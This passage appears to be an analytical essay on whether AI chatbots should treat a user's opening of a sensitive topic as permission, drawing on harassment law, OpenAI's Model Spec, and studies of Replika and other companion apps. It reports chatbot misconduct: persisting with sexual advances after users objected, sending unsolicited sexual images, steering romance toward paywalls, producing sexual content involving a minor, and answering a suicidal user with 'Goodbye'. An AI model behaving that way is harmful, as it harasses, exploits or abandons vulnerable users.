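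Another criticism is that the test treats employees as sexually available until they object. The legal scholar Susan Estrich contrasted a doctor, who may need a patient's informed agreement before touching her, with a boss, who "may freely touch any woman subordinate" until she shows that she does not agree. A defender could fairly answer that nobody seeks informed consent before telling a joke or asking a colleague to dinner, and that working life would be bleak if they had to. But a plaintiff must also prove conduct so severe or pervasive that a reasonable person would find it abusive. Very few people welcome such conduct, so it makes more sense to presume that the plaintiff did not want it.

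Critics also say that judges have brought old ideas about rape into employment law. Defence lawyers in rape trials used to dwell on what the victim wore, whom she had slept with and how hard she resisted, and employers have relied on similar evidence. The defenders' best answer is that courts cannot avoid some inquiry into consent, because one person may welcome a kiss that would distress another. They can add that *Meritor* protects employees more than a simple consent rule would, since someone who submits to sex out of fear can still win.

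Courts have not always honoured that protection. In *Souther v. Posen Construction* (2013), an employee's boss began an affair with her that allegedly lasted five years. She testified that she thought she would lose her job if she refused him, and the company did lay her off around the time he lost interest. The courts held, without a trial, that his conduct was not unwelcome. A jury might well have disbelieved her, but the judges came close to the reasoning that the Supreme Court had rejected in *Meritor*. The case also shows that who started the affair can matter very little, since the record indicated that the boss did.

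The test seems to work especially badly for a first act, which nobody can refuse in advance. If a plaintiff must show through her own conduct that a grope was unwelcome, the harasser appears to face no liability for the first one. *The Unwelcome Requirement in Sexual Harassment* offers the partial answer that she can make her objection known immediately afterwards, which helps her prove her case, although the grope has already happened.

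*Henson* provides a better answer. An employee who has done nothing to "solicit or incite" the first act meets that half of the case's definition of unwelcome conduct even if she has said nothing, and the act itself may be enough to show that she did not want it. The objection therefore defeats a rule that requires a protest, but not one that requires an invitation. This favours initiator rules, because an AI that needs an invitation before it says something sexual cannot find the user's limits by giving them an unpleasant surprise first.

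The last complaint, which the EEOC drew from *Harris*, is that the test is redundant. *The Unwelcome Requirement in Sexual Harassment* replies that some people do welcome treatment they experience as abusive. It cites a report that up to 14 per cent of American men and 11 per cent of American women had engaged in sadomasochistic activity, though other studies found much lower rates, and a survey in which 39 per cent of workers had dated a colleague. Someone in both groups might welcome hostile treatment from a partner at work. This is possible but strained, since a person who enjoys such treatment would be unlikely to tell a court that it had made her workplace abusive. *Henson*'s separate question of who provoked the conduct is a stronger reply.

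### Testing the remedies

Many reformers would make welcomeness an affirmative defence, meaning that the employer would have to raise the issue and prove that the plaintiff welcomed the conduct. *Unwelcomeness Reconsidered* supports the idea but concedes that the change may have little effect on its own. In practice, the issue seldom comes up unless the employer raises it, and a judge who thinks that "not now" weakens a refusal will still think so if the employer has the burden of proof.

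The note therefore also urges judges to decide disputes about welcomeness at summary judgment only in rare cases. That would have let the plaintiffs in *Mangrum* and *Souther* explain themselves to a jury, but it would not have helped Reed, who lost at trial.

*The Unwelcome Requirement in Sexual Harassment* would shift the burden only when the accused was a supervisor, and would limit the evidence. The employer could rely only on words exchanged between the two people that amounted to an unambiguous invitation. Silence would not count, nor would anything the plaintiff had said to somebody else. These limits fit the psychology well, because they exclude the evidence that powerful people seem most likely to misread. They may be a little too tight, since a gesture can be as clear as a sentence. B. Glenn George, whom the note cites, would admit specific words or gestures.

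Oshige proposed the purest initiator rule in this literature. She would also make the employer prove welcomeness as a defence, but the only question would be whether the plaintiff "actually initiated the conduct". Reed would have had a much stronger case under this rule, because her jokes had not initiated the handcuffing or the use of the cattle prod.

*Souther* is a harder test of Oshige's initiator rule. The boss made the first move, so the employer would have no defence even if the couple had been happily in love for five years. Oshige avoids much of this problem by also requiring the plaintiff to prove that her supervisor treated her differently because of her sex and in a way that reflected demeaning stereotypes about women. A happy affair might not meet that requirement. The initiator rule can be so strict because this separate requirement about the nature of the conduct limits which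 claims succeed.

Others would keep the burden of proof where it is but judge welcomeness from a different point of view. *The Unwelcome Requirement in Sexual Harassment* argues for the viewpoint of a reasonable person in the accused's position. It says this would encourage people to speak up at the time, which might stop the harassment sooner. The First Circuit has come close to this view, expecting a man to pay attention to a woman's signals and a woman to make her objections clear. The Ninth Circuit instead looks at the plaintiff's own feelings, because whether someone welcomes a proposition depends on their circumstances.

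The reasonable-accused standard is fair to a person who made an understandable mistake. But its results depend on how much the judge thinks a reasonable person understands about fear and politeness. The judge in *Blades* expected the accused to read body language, while the judge in *Mangrum* did not expect a man to understand "I'm busy" as a refusal.

Chambers (2002), in *(Un)Welcome Conduct and the Sexually Hostile Environment*, would drop the requirement but let courts use evidence of welcomeness in some cases to help set damages. A plaintiff who had swapped dirty jokes for a year might then win less for the distress that similar jokes caused her, instead of losing the case. This suits mixed cases like Ryan's better than a yes-or-no answer. But it wouldn't spare plaintiffs much embarrassment, because the employer would still want to tell the jury about the jokes.

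The simplest proposal is to abolish the requirement. The legal scholar L. Camille Hébert argues that the other elements are enough to defeat claims over conduct the plaintiff did not find offensive. She also points out that courts have generally not asked victims of racial or religious harassment to prove that it was unwelcome.

The Third Circuit declined to impose the requirement as early as 1990, so its later cases help test what abolition would change. In *Clegg*, sixteen years later, the employer still argued that the plaintiff had welcomed the conduct, and the judges still had to decide what her email proved. *Unwelcomeness Reconsidered* favours abolition but expects the same thing to happen elsewhere, warning that judges who distrust plaintiffs may move their doubts to the question of whether the workplace was subjectively hostile.

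### Unwanted conduct in Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have kept the idea of unwelcomeness but apply it somewhat differently. Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines harassment as "unwanted conduct" that has the purpose or effect of violating a person's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment for them. To judge the effect, a tribunal considers the complainant's perception, the other circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. In *Janzen v. Platy Enterprises* (1989), Canada's Supreme Court described sexual harassment as unwelcome sexual conduct that harms the work environment or a person's job. Ontario's Human Rights Code comes close to the reasonable-accused standard, since it covers comments or conduct that a person knows, or should reasonably know, are unwelcome.

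British judges have also considered whether a first act can count as unwanted. In *Insitu Cleaning v. Heads* (1995), a manager made a remark about an employee's breasts. The employer argued that a single remark could not be "unwanted" until he had made it and she had rejected it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal dismissed this argument because it would allow any harasser to say that he was only testing whether the woman minded.

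Four years later, in *Reed and Bull Information Systems v. Stedman*, the same tribunal in effect set out a sliding scale. A woman does not have to say in advance that she doesn't want a colleague to touch her sexually, so such conduct is unwelcome unless she has invited it. If she objects to something that most people would consider unexceptional, she has to make her objection clear, though walking out of the room may be enough. An AI company could adopt a similar scale, letting its model make a mild joke without an invitation but never a sexual advance.

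## The case for letting the user's opening count

Under a sliding scale like the British tribunal's, an AI may write some things only if the user has invited them. The three main arguments for this are that adults should choose their own subjects, that unsolicited content reaches people who never chose it, and that material users already have does them little extra harm.

The position is most defensible when limited to content that is objectionable mainly because the reader did not want it, such as crude jokes, insults, flirting and, for adults, erotica. It does not oblige the AI to grant every request, and OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits some requests no matter who makes them.

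The Spec has no general rule about who introduced a topic. But several of its rules depend on what the user has asked for or supplied, and some of OpenAI's reasons for those rules support letting the user's opening count.

### Adults choose their subjects

In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers, and defends the "freedom to have, hear, and discuss ideas". An adult who asks for a filthy limerick, or for a frank talk about dying, is using that freedom. Refusing puts the company's taste ahead of the user's, but an AI that only avoids raising such subjects itself overrules nobody, because the user can still bring them up.

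The user does not have to justify the request. When someone's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, OpenAI wants the model to assume the best and help, and never to question people about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. It expects the model to have a stronger reason for speaking unprompted. In one example, a user on a video call leaves a pan on a lit stove and walks out of view. The model should say nothing until black smoke rises from the pan, and warning the user earlier counts as a mistake.

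OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue goals beyond their instructions, including revenue for the company. A lonely user may decide that they want a romance, but a model under this rule should not decide that for them.

One objection is that some people want to talk about a subject but can't bring themselves to raise it. An AI that always waited for the user to begin would fail someone who can't say that their partner hits them. A defender can answer that an initiator rule need not forbid questions. Asking whether things are all right at home is very different from describing violence to someone who came for help with a spreadsheet.

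### The cost of a surprise

People who ask for something have a rough idea of what they will get and have shown that they want it. An AI that raises a sensitive topic first does so with everyone, whether or not they want it.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share *p* of an app's users would enjoy flirting. If the AI waits, each of them bears a small cost *c*, the trouble of asking. If the AI flirts first, each of the others suffers a harm *d*. Flirting first is better overall only if

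*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *d*

If half the users want to flirt, the AI should flirt first only if an unwanted advance is less bad than having to ask. If nine in ten want to, it should do so only if an unwanted advance is less than nine times as bad as having to ask. Asking takes just one typed sentence, so waiting will usually be the better policy for sexual content, even in an app where most users would say yes.

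Comparing the harms in the same way favours mentioning suicide even when the user hasn't. Few people who ask where to buy a rope are in danger, but those who are may die if nobody mentions suicide, while the rest would feel only a moment's awkwardness if someone did. The surprise argument therefore supports silence only on topics that users can easily ask about and would find unpleasant to have raised unexpectedly.

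### What Replika's users complained about

The best evidence that such surprises upset people comes from reviews of Replika, a companion app that its maker, Luka, has marketed as "a companion who cares". In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) examined complaints about the app's sexual behaviour. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews, then used software to select the 35,105 with a negative tone.

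Two annotators then labelled a sample of 500 reviews by whether each contained a complaint of unwanted sexual behaviour, and they agreed almost perfectly. Labels from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo largely matched theirs on the same sample. The model flagged 1,040 of the full 35,105 reviews, and the annotators read these and removed 240 false positives, leaving 800.

The researchers sorted the 800 by what had happened. A review could go into more than one category.

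| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent sexual behaviour, often after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Romantic or sexual openings that led to a paywall | 93 | 11.6% |
| Failure of safety measures, such as downvotes or relationship settings | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the chat | 79 | 9.9% |
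| Uncomfortable role play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

One reviewer had picked the "brother" setting so that the character would not make advances, and it made them anyway. Another was offered blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message. Some people were badly shaken, including one who reported panic attacks and sleepless nights.

The app could also be too strict with people who raised sex themselves. One reviewer could not mention a "somewhat sexual" problem without paying, which Namvarpour and colleagues attribute to a crude keyword filter that reserved such topics for premium users. An initiator rule would have let this reviewer discuss the problem and prevented Replika's sexual advances to people who had not asked for them.

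Luka's decisions seem to have affected the number of complaints. Complaints peaked at 2.97 per cent of a month's reviews in December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male characters, and fell sharply after it restricted erotic role play following action by Italy's data protection authority. Press coverage and changes in who was using the app may also have contributed, so the timing doesn't prove that the features caused the complaints.

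The study can't show how common the problem was. The 22.1 per cent is a share of 800 complaints, not of Replika's users. The 800 make up about 2.3 per cent of the negative reviews, but most people never review an app, and Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy users may be overrepresented. The researchers also kept only negative reviews, which excluded satisfied users who liked the flirting. On the other hand, they could have undercounted complaints, because the annotators did not read the tens of thousands of reviews that the model had not selected.

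The researchers also couldn't establish who raised the topic first, because they had reviews but no transcripts. A reviewer who blames the AI may have forgotten or left out an earlier joke, and two-fifths of the complaints contain too little detail to reconstruct the conversation. The reviewers' ages are also unknown, except where people volunteered them, as 21 self-described minors did.

The largest specific category, in which the AI carries on after "stop", gives the initiator rule only limited support, because that is bad behaviour even if the user started the conversation about sex. The early advances are better evidence, since someone seven messages into a chat has had little chance to invite them. The "brother" case is also good evidence, because the user had stated a preference in the app's settings. These complaints support the claim that unsolicited sexual content can distress people,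 but they don't show how many people it distresses.

### Text the user already has

Someone who pastes in a gory passage and asks for a French translation already has the gory content, so refusing to translate it does little to protect them.

OpenAI uses this argument to justify an exception for two of its categories of forbidden output. "Restricted" content includes dangerous instructions and private data about people, and "sensitive" content includes erotica and gore. If the user has supplied either kind, the model may translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or reformat it, or correct its grammar. OpenAI reasons that when the user already has the content, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal". It adds that ordinary software can do many of these tasks, and that people have good reasons to want them done, such as moderating online posts.

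In one example, a user uploads a directory of a school's former pupils and asks for a file with just their names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce it. However, the model should refuse if a user asks for a mayor's personal mobile number. Both requests involve private phone numbers, but only the first user supplied them.

The exception has strict limits:

- The model may use only what is in the user's material. It may not fill in missing parts, add new forbidden content or correct instructions for doing harm.
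- The user has to include the content itself. A title or a link does not entitle them to have the model fetch the rest.
- Sexual content involving minors is never eligible.
- The exception lifts only the rules on restricted and sensitive content, so the model must still obey the others. A research purpose does not widen it.
- It covers information, not actions. The model can't carry out a forbidden act because someone has called it a translation.

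The argument that the AI adds little harm depends on the user already having the exact text. A user who mentions explosives first may not have a recipe, and the AI would add a great deal of danger by writing one. The argument therefore supports a rule about text the user supplied much better than a rule about who raised the topic.

The added harm is not always small, even when the user supplies the text. A tidy list of phone numbers is easier to misuse than a long PDF, and the former pupils had no say. OpenAI's point about other software is a reasonable reply, since anyone with a spreadsheet program and some patience could make the same list. The company also allows for precautions outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity.

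### Insults on request, and permission by implication

OpenAI has a different rule for insults. It tells the model not to engage in "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless someone explicitly instructs it to and no other principle forbids it. The balding professor who types "Roast me" has given that instruction, so a refusal would break the Spec. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI explains that such a request generally outranks the policy against abuse because the policy has lower authority.

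In the companion example, a user writes that they hate a co-worker who types slowly. OpenAI wants the model to sympathise with the frustration, and treats a sarcastic remark about the co-worker as a violation. The user introduced both the co-worker and the hostility, so a rule based only on who started the insults would let the AI join in. OpenAI's rule does not allow this, because complaining about someone is not the same as asking for mockery.

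The rule goes further than the argument from autonomy because, as worded, it does not require the person who asks for the insults to be their target. The professor is entitled to have his own hairline mocked, but his freedom to choose a subject is a poor reason for mocking a colleague who never agreed to it. The rule's defenders have to argue that a private joke does the colleague no harm, and that argument no longer holds once somebody forwards the joke.

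A user can permit some behaviour without asking for it. OpenAI calls its most flexible defaults "guidelines", and a user can override these implicitly, through the context of the conversation, background knowledge or their history with the model. In the pirate example, the AI swears first, but it does so because of the character the user chose. Leniency is sensible here because, if the AI guesses wrong, the user reads one rude word and asks it to stop.

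By contrast, OpenAI forbids erotica by default outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts, and neither users nor developers can override this rule. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train gets one without the explicit details.

| Content | What the user has to do | What the AI may then write |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing in character | Imply it, for instance by asking for a realistic pirate | The swearing |
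| Mockery | Ask for it explicitly | Jokes that break no other rule, such as the ban on hateful content |
| Restricted or sensitive text | Supply the text and ask for a permitted change | The same material in another form |
| New erotica | A request alone is not enough | A version without explicit detail |

These rules come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI lists no changes to them in its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 versions, though it mentions small edits in both. The abuse rule and the implied permissions depend on the ranking of instructions. Mowshowitz found that this ranking was still in place after the October 2026 rewrite.

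### Erotica for adults who ask

OpenAI has also considered allowing erotica when an adult asks for it. After it published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts, while still prohibiting uses such as sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

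That same month the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, and promised that people would get it only if they asked. This was close to a pure initiator rule, because whether a story was acceptable would depend on whether the adult had requested it.

OpenAI postponed the launch and then shelved the plan in March 2026. In September it still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still applied its existing restrictions to requests for erotic content, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

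The delay points to a practical condition on the principle, though it does not refute it. Before a company lets the user's opening count for sexual content, it needs some way of knowing that the user is an adult. The autonomy argument is about adults, and a request from a fourteen-year-old can look exactly like one from a forty-year-old. A Crítica reports that the plan depended on OpenAI being able to check ages and keep minors out.

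### How far does an opening go?

The position is weakest on how much of a subject the user wants. An opening may show that they want the subject without showing how much, and age checks can't settle that either.

The professor's request leaves the AI to choose the jokes. In OpenAI's sample reply, the model makes fun of his height, his hairline and computer science, all of which he had mentioned, but doesn't joke about his marriage. Reading an opening this narrowly is safe, and it works well when the user has supplied details. It helps less when a user asks for "something dirty", because the AI then has to decide nearly everything.

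Some Replika users clearly introduced romance by selecting the "romantic partner" setting, but still complained that the character was more sexual than they expected or wanted. One had paid five dollars for the setting and described what followed as assault by role play. A rule based only on who introduced romance would count all of the sexual content as solicited.

Namvarpour and colleagues propose a stricter standard, affirmative consent, which must be voluntary, informed, specific, reversible and not burdensome. They suggest that companion apps let users set limits at the start, provide a safeword that always works and check regularly that the user is comfortable. Merely introducing a topic doesn't meet the requirement that consent be specific. But if the AI needs new consent before each escalation, the checks may become burdensome, which the standard also forbids.

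OpenAI has faced this problem with AI agents that book travel or edit files. It wants the user and the agent to agree in advance on what the task covers, but warns that asking for confirmation too often could train people to approve everything automatically. Similarly, a user who has tapped "yes" four times during a love scene may tap it a fifth time without thinking.

A defender of the initiator rule can apply it separately to each level of explicitness, as the court did in the Puerto Rico case, but the AI still has to decide where one level ends and whether a vague request covers the next. Someone who writes "go on" after a kiss in a love scene may want another kiss or a sex scene, and knowing that the user started the love scene doesn't help the AI decide which.

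## The case for judging content and effects whoever raised the topic

A user who starts a love scene gives the AI a subject but very little guidance about where to stop. People who favour a content rule would have the AI decide that by judging the content of the next passage and its likely effects.

People who would judge content and effects, whoever raised the topic, argue that a request doesn't make harmful content harmless, so an AI that is less careful whenever the user goes first will sometimes help to hurt someone. They add that some dangers go unmentioned unless the AI brings them up, so someone will sometimes come to harm if it waits to be asked.

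### Whose objection a request removes

A user's request doesn't remove the objections of people outside the chat. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who likes taunting another child at school for being gay asks for new taunts. The user introduced the child, the taunts and the topic of sexuality, but the model should still refuse. It should also refuse to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join ISIS, even with a disclaimer at the top.

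Defenders of a narrow initiator rule can accept all of this. The two sides disagree more when the person at risk is the user who asked.

A request normally deserves respect because people know a good deal about their own interests, but despair, psychosis and mania can all interfere with that knowledge. OpenAI describes a user who is stressed by the belief that television newscasters are reading their thoughts, and who wants help listing the reasons they might be a target. It forbids a reply that suggests hidden microphones, a tapped phone and satellites. Such a reply would give the user new reasons to believe the delusion, even though the user raised it.

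In another example, a user who has gone two nights without sleep feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland tomorrow. Flight prices are harmless in themselves, so a rule based only on the content of the reply would let the AI list them. But OpenAI wants the model to suggest rest and a conversation with someone the user trusts. The position therefore has to cover effects as well as content.

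What the user says can even count against them. If someone says they want help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume, the AI should refuse, but it should give the answer, about 4.19 cubic metres, to someone who asks only for the volume of such a bomb. The calculation is school geometry in both cases, but OpenAI reasons that helping after the user has stated an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse it. The user introduced bombs both times, so a rule based on who raised the topic can't explain why the answers differ.

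### Returning a declaration of love

Love is a harder case, because a lonely adult who falls for an AI may be sane and is hurting nobody else. In OpenAI's example, a user says they are developing romantic feelings for the model and asks whether that is okay. The approved reply kindly calls the closeness natural and says the feelings are okay if they don't affect the user's real-life relationships or make them withdraw from what matters. In the forbidden reply, the AI claims to feel a special connection too and to see the user as other people never could.

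The Spec bars any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and neither users nor developers can override this rule. Without it, an AI that could discuss any subject the user raised would be free to return a user's declaration of love.

The argument for overriding an adult's choice here is that any harm would build up slowly. A user can judge whether tonight's affectionate message is pleasant, but can't easily judge how several hundred of them will affect their friendships. An AI that answers every confession of affection with a stronger one may also create the attachment that the user then gives as a reason to continue.

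One serious objection is that adults are free to pursue attachments that their friends think are bad for them. Another is that some users seem to benefit. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of Replika users in which 3 per cent credited the chatbot with alleviating suicidal thoughts. That figure is self-reported, but a rule that weighs effects has to take it into account.

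OpenAI seems unsure about the effects. When it shelved its plan to let adults request erotica in ChatGPT, it said it wanted to research sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Reliable age checks would not have answered that concern, because it applies even to adults who explicitly ask for the content.

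Even so, uncertainty about effects is a better reason for an AI to be cautious about declaring exclusive love for a user than about writing a single explicit story. The story may do little more than entertain, but telling users that nobody else understands them gives them a reason to stop looking for someone who might.

### Users under 18

Most people reject the idea that a child's invitation excuses an adult's sexual conduct. OpenAI takes a similar view of its models. In December 2025 it published under-18 principles with four commitments: put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what to expect. OpenAI asks for extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexualised roleplay, graphic content, dangerous activities and substances, body image and disordered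 eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret, where the teenager's wish for secrecy is part of the danger.

OpenAI tightened these rules in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the model should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. So the model should not respond romantically even if the teenager flirts first.

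Protecting minors in this way also restricts adults who are mistaken for minors, until they prove their age. OpenAI places users in the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. In its December 2025 plans, the company said it would also default to the teenage version when it wasn't confident of someone's age, and let adults verify theirs. For sexual content this restriction seems reasonable, since an adult can correct the mistake, while a child mistaken for an adult may not know it has happened.

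These protections help only if the model follows them. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the promised guardrails were not working in the same tests. These failures are a reason to doubt OpenAI's execution, but they are not evidence that the teenagers would have been safer if the model had given more weight to who raised the topic.

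### Chatbots that follow the user's lead

Chu and colleagues give some idea of what happens when chatbots follow the user's lead. They collected posts from Reddit forums about companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai, between January 2022 and December 2023. The images in these posts included 39,554 screenshots of chats. The researchers used an AI model to extract the text and identify the speakers, then kept the dialogues in which both sides wrote something. This left more than 30,000 exchanges, with a median length of five turns.

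Chu and colleagues ran the dialogues through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text from 0 to 1 for harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other categories. They counted a turn with a score above 0.5 as extreme, and found at least one extreme turn in 26.78 per cent of the dialogues.

Average scores within each dialogue did not differ significantly between users and chatbots for harassment (*p* = 0.49) or sexual content (*p* = 0.84). A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. These high values don't prove that the two sides were equal, but a large average gap would have been hard to miss in a collection this big. The chatbots scored modestly lower than users for violence and self-harm.

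The link between one turn and the next was weaker than those averages might suggest. In the researchers' statistical model, if a user's turn rises from 0 to 1 on the sexual scale, the chatbot's reply rises by only about 0.21, and for harassment the figure is about 0.12.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sort the chatbots' replies to extreme messages into five types. By its count, the chatbots played along with roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the sexual and violent messages and about 45 per cent of the harassing ones. They refused or deflected fewer than 10 per cent. When users wrote about self-harm, polite refusals rose to about 12 per cent, and about 27 per cent of the replies were incoherent or gave no answer. These shares are rough, because GPT-4.1's labels were only 61.3 per cent accurate when two people checked 100 of them.

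"Playing along" is also a measure of compliance, which is not always harmful. When a user announced the murder of a character's entire family, the chatbot called the user a monster, which is a reasonable line in a violent story. An adult who wrote a sex scene and got one back may have been delighted. Someone who thinks it should matter that the user raised the topic would see nothing wrong with either reply.

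A user told a chatbot that nobody would miss them and that they would try to end their life that night. The chatbot answered, "Goodbye". The user had introduced suicide, and the chatbot stayed on the topic and added nothing more explicit. This answer is hard to defend, but a rule about who raised the topic gives no grounds for objecting to the reply unless it is combined with a rule about effects.

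The dialogues are a poor sample of ordinary use because users chose which ones to post. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to share sensational exchanges, so the 26.78 per cent is probably well above the rate in everyday chats. The screenshots also date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

Humour and entertainment formed the largest theme in the replies to posts with harmful content, accounting for over a quarter of the topics. In one case a chatbot had produced a sexual fantasy involving a minor, and the most popular comments praised the app. Such enthusiasm shows that people welcomed the content, but it is no evidence that the content was acceptable.

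Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges. Their own counts of when each side first crossed the 0.5 threshold are less clear:

| Category | Users, turn 1 | Chatbots, turn 1 | Users, turns 1–4 | Chatbots, turns 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 164 | 70 |
| Sexual content | 674 | 383 | 1,268 | 1,262 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 1,476 | 1,909 |
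| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,947 | 2,339 |

On the first turn, users account for more cases than chatbots in every category. Over the first four turns, the two totals are almost equal for sexual content, but chatbots account for more of the violence and harassment. Some of the chatbots' later messages were presumably reactions to users, and a screenshot starts wherever the user cropped it, so the totals can't show who began. A company applying a content rule would not need to know, because it could see from the two messages alone that "Goodbye" was the wrong answer.

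### When the AI should speak first

The case also covers dangers that users never ask about. Suppose a user is streaming video to the AI while working beneath scaffolding that looks ready to fall. OpenAI wants the model to interrupt with a warning. In unclear cases, such as the unattended pan, the model should wait until it has enough evidence of imminent danger. Whether the model should speak up depends on how likely and how close the harm is, even if the user hasn't mentioned safety.

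The jobless user's question about where to buy a rope raises the same problem in words. OpenAI forbids a reply that sympathises and then answers the question as asked, by recommending hardware stores and Amazon. The approved reply suggests a crisis helpline instead. OpenAI applies its guidance on suicide whenever the context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if the user hasn't mentioned wanting to die.

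Avoiding the subject after the user has raised it is a failure too. If a user says they might kill themselves, OpenAI counts it as a violation for the model to say it isn't comfortable talking about this and suggest another topic. An AI company worried about sensitive content might be tempted by that reply because it contains none.

### Does asking about suicide put the idea in someone's head?

An AI that mentions suicide first could do harm if the mention itself made people suicidal. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly by comparing people before and after being asked about suicide, or by comparing people who were asked with people who were not.

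*Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould et al., 2005) reports one of the best-known trials, conducted in six high schools in New York State. The researchers randomly assigned classes to a survey with questions about suicide (1,172 students) or one without them (1,170 students). Two days later, both groups answered questions about suicide. Of the students whose first survey had included such questions, 4.7 per cent reported suicidal thoughts since that survey, compared with 3.9 per cent of the others (*p* = 0.49).

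A difference that small could easily be due to chance, although a trial of this size can't rule out a rise of a percentage point or two. The results for the students at most risk are more reassuring. When the first survey had asked about suicide, students with symptoms of depression were less distressed, and those who had previously attempted suicide reported fewer suicidal thoughts.

Reviews of the wider research reached similar conclusions. *Does Asking about Suicide and Related Behaviours Induce Suicidal Ideation?* (Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues, 2014) examined 13 studies of adolescents and adults, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (Christopher DeCou and Matthew Schumann, 2018) pooled the results of 13 studies and found no significant harmful effect.

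This evidence supports asking about suicide but doesn't support describing methods. Most of the people asking were researchers and clinicians, who could arrange help for anyone who said yes. A chatbot's question may have a different effect, particularly on a user who has seen it several times that week after harmless remarks and has learned to avoid certain words. But the usual argument for not asking, that the question itself is dangerous, looks weak.

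### Victoria's ban on raising assisted dying

The assisted dying law in the Australian state of Victoria shows what can happen when professionals have to wait to be asked. The law, which was passed in 2017 and took effect in 2019, lets some terminally ill adults obtain help to die. Under section 8, a health practitioner caring for a patient could not suggest assisted dying or start a discussion about it, but could explain the option in full if the patient asked. Breaking this rule was unprofessional conduct.

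This was an almost pure initiator rule, meant to protect patients who might be open to suggestion or pressure. A sick person who depends on a doctor may hear any mention of assisted dying as a recommendation, or as a hint that further treatment isn't worth the trouble. Because of this risk, and because the decision is irreversible, the case for an initiator rule should be as strong here as anywhere.

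*Participating Doctors' Perspectives on the Regulation of Voluntary Assisted Dying in Victoria* (Lindy Willmott, Ben White and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 32 doctors who had taken part in the system. They identified the ban on doctors raising the subject first as one of its problems. A patient can't ask for an option they have never heard of, and those least likely to have heard of it are often those who already find the health system hardest to use. The ban also made it awkward to respond to a patient who said something like "I've had enough", since the doctor had to decide whether this counted as asking.

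The doctors had all chosen to take part in assisted dying, so they were more likely than most to dislike an obstacle to it. The study is good evidence that the ban had drawbacks, but interviews with doctors can't show how many patients the ban protected from unwelcome pressure.

Western Australia's 2019 law instead regulates the content of the conversation and lets either the patient or the practitioner begin it. Doctors and nurse practitioners may raise assisted dying if, at the same time, they tell the patient about treatment, palliative care and the likely results of each. In late 2025, Victoria's parliament passed amendments to lift its ban and let health practitioners raise the subject.

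The change doesn't prove that the fear of undue influence was mistaken, since legislators may have decided that keeping patients ignorant was worse. It also doesn't mean that a chatbot should mention assisted dying to unhappy people. A doctor who raises the option knows the patient's diagnosis and is accountable for the conversation, while an AI may be talking to a healthy nineteen-year-old who has just failed an exam. A content rule can take account of that difference, but a rule against raising the topic unasked treats the doctor and the chatbot alike.

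### The same words, asked for and not

Defenders of initiator rules can reply with an example in which an AI sends the same explicit paragraph to two adults, one who asked for it and one who asked for a lasagne recipe. If we judged only the words, we would have to judge both messages the same way, yet almost everyone would think the AI had treated the person who wanted a recipe worse. The complaints from Replika's users suggest that this intuition reflects real distress.

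A content rule could forbid both messages, as OpenAI's rule on explicit erotica does. That is at least consistent, but it denies the adult something they asked for. It also leaves unexplained why sending the paragraph to the cook would be the worse mistake, and a company with limited time to fix its model's failures needs to know which ones matter most.

The better answer is to appeal to effects. The same paragraph does more harm in one chat than in the other because it startles and perhaps disgusts the cook but pleases the other adult. This is convincing, but it makes who raised the topic relevant again. To predict the effect, the AI has to know whether the user wanted the paragraph, and a request is the most obvious sign that they did. Someone who judges by effects can therefore agree that unprompted sexual remarks are worse, but can't also say that it never matters who raised the topic.

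People would still disagree to some extent even with perfect information about effects. Suppose a companion app could predict, almost without error, which of its users would enjoy an unexpected sexual advance. If only effects matter, the AI may as well make the advance to those users so that they don't have to ask. Someone who believes that adults are entitled to choose what they talk about would still want the AI to wait for the user to raise the subject.

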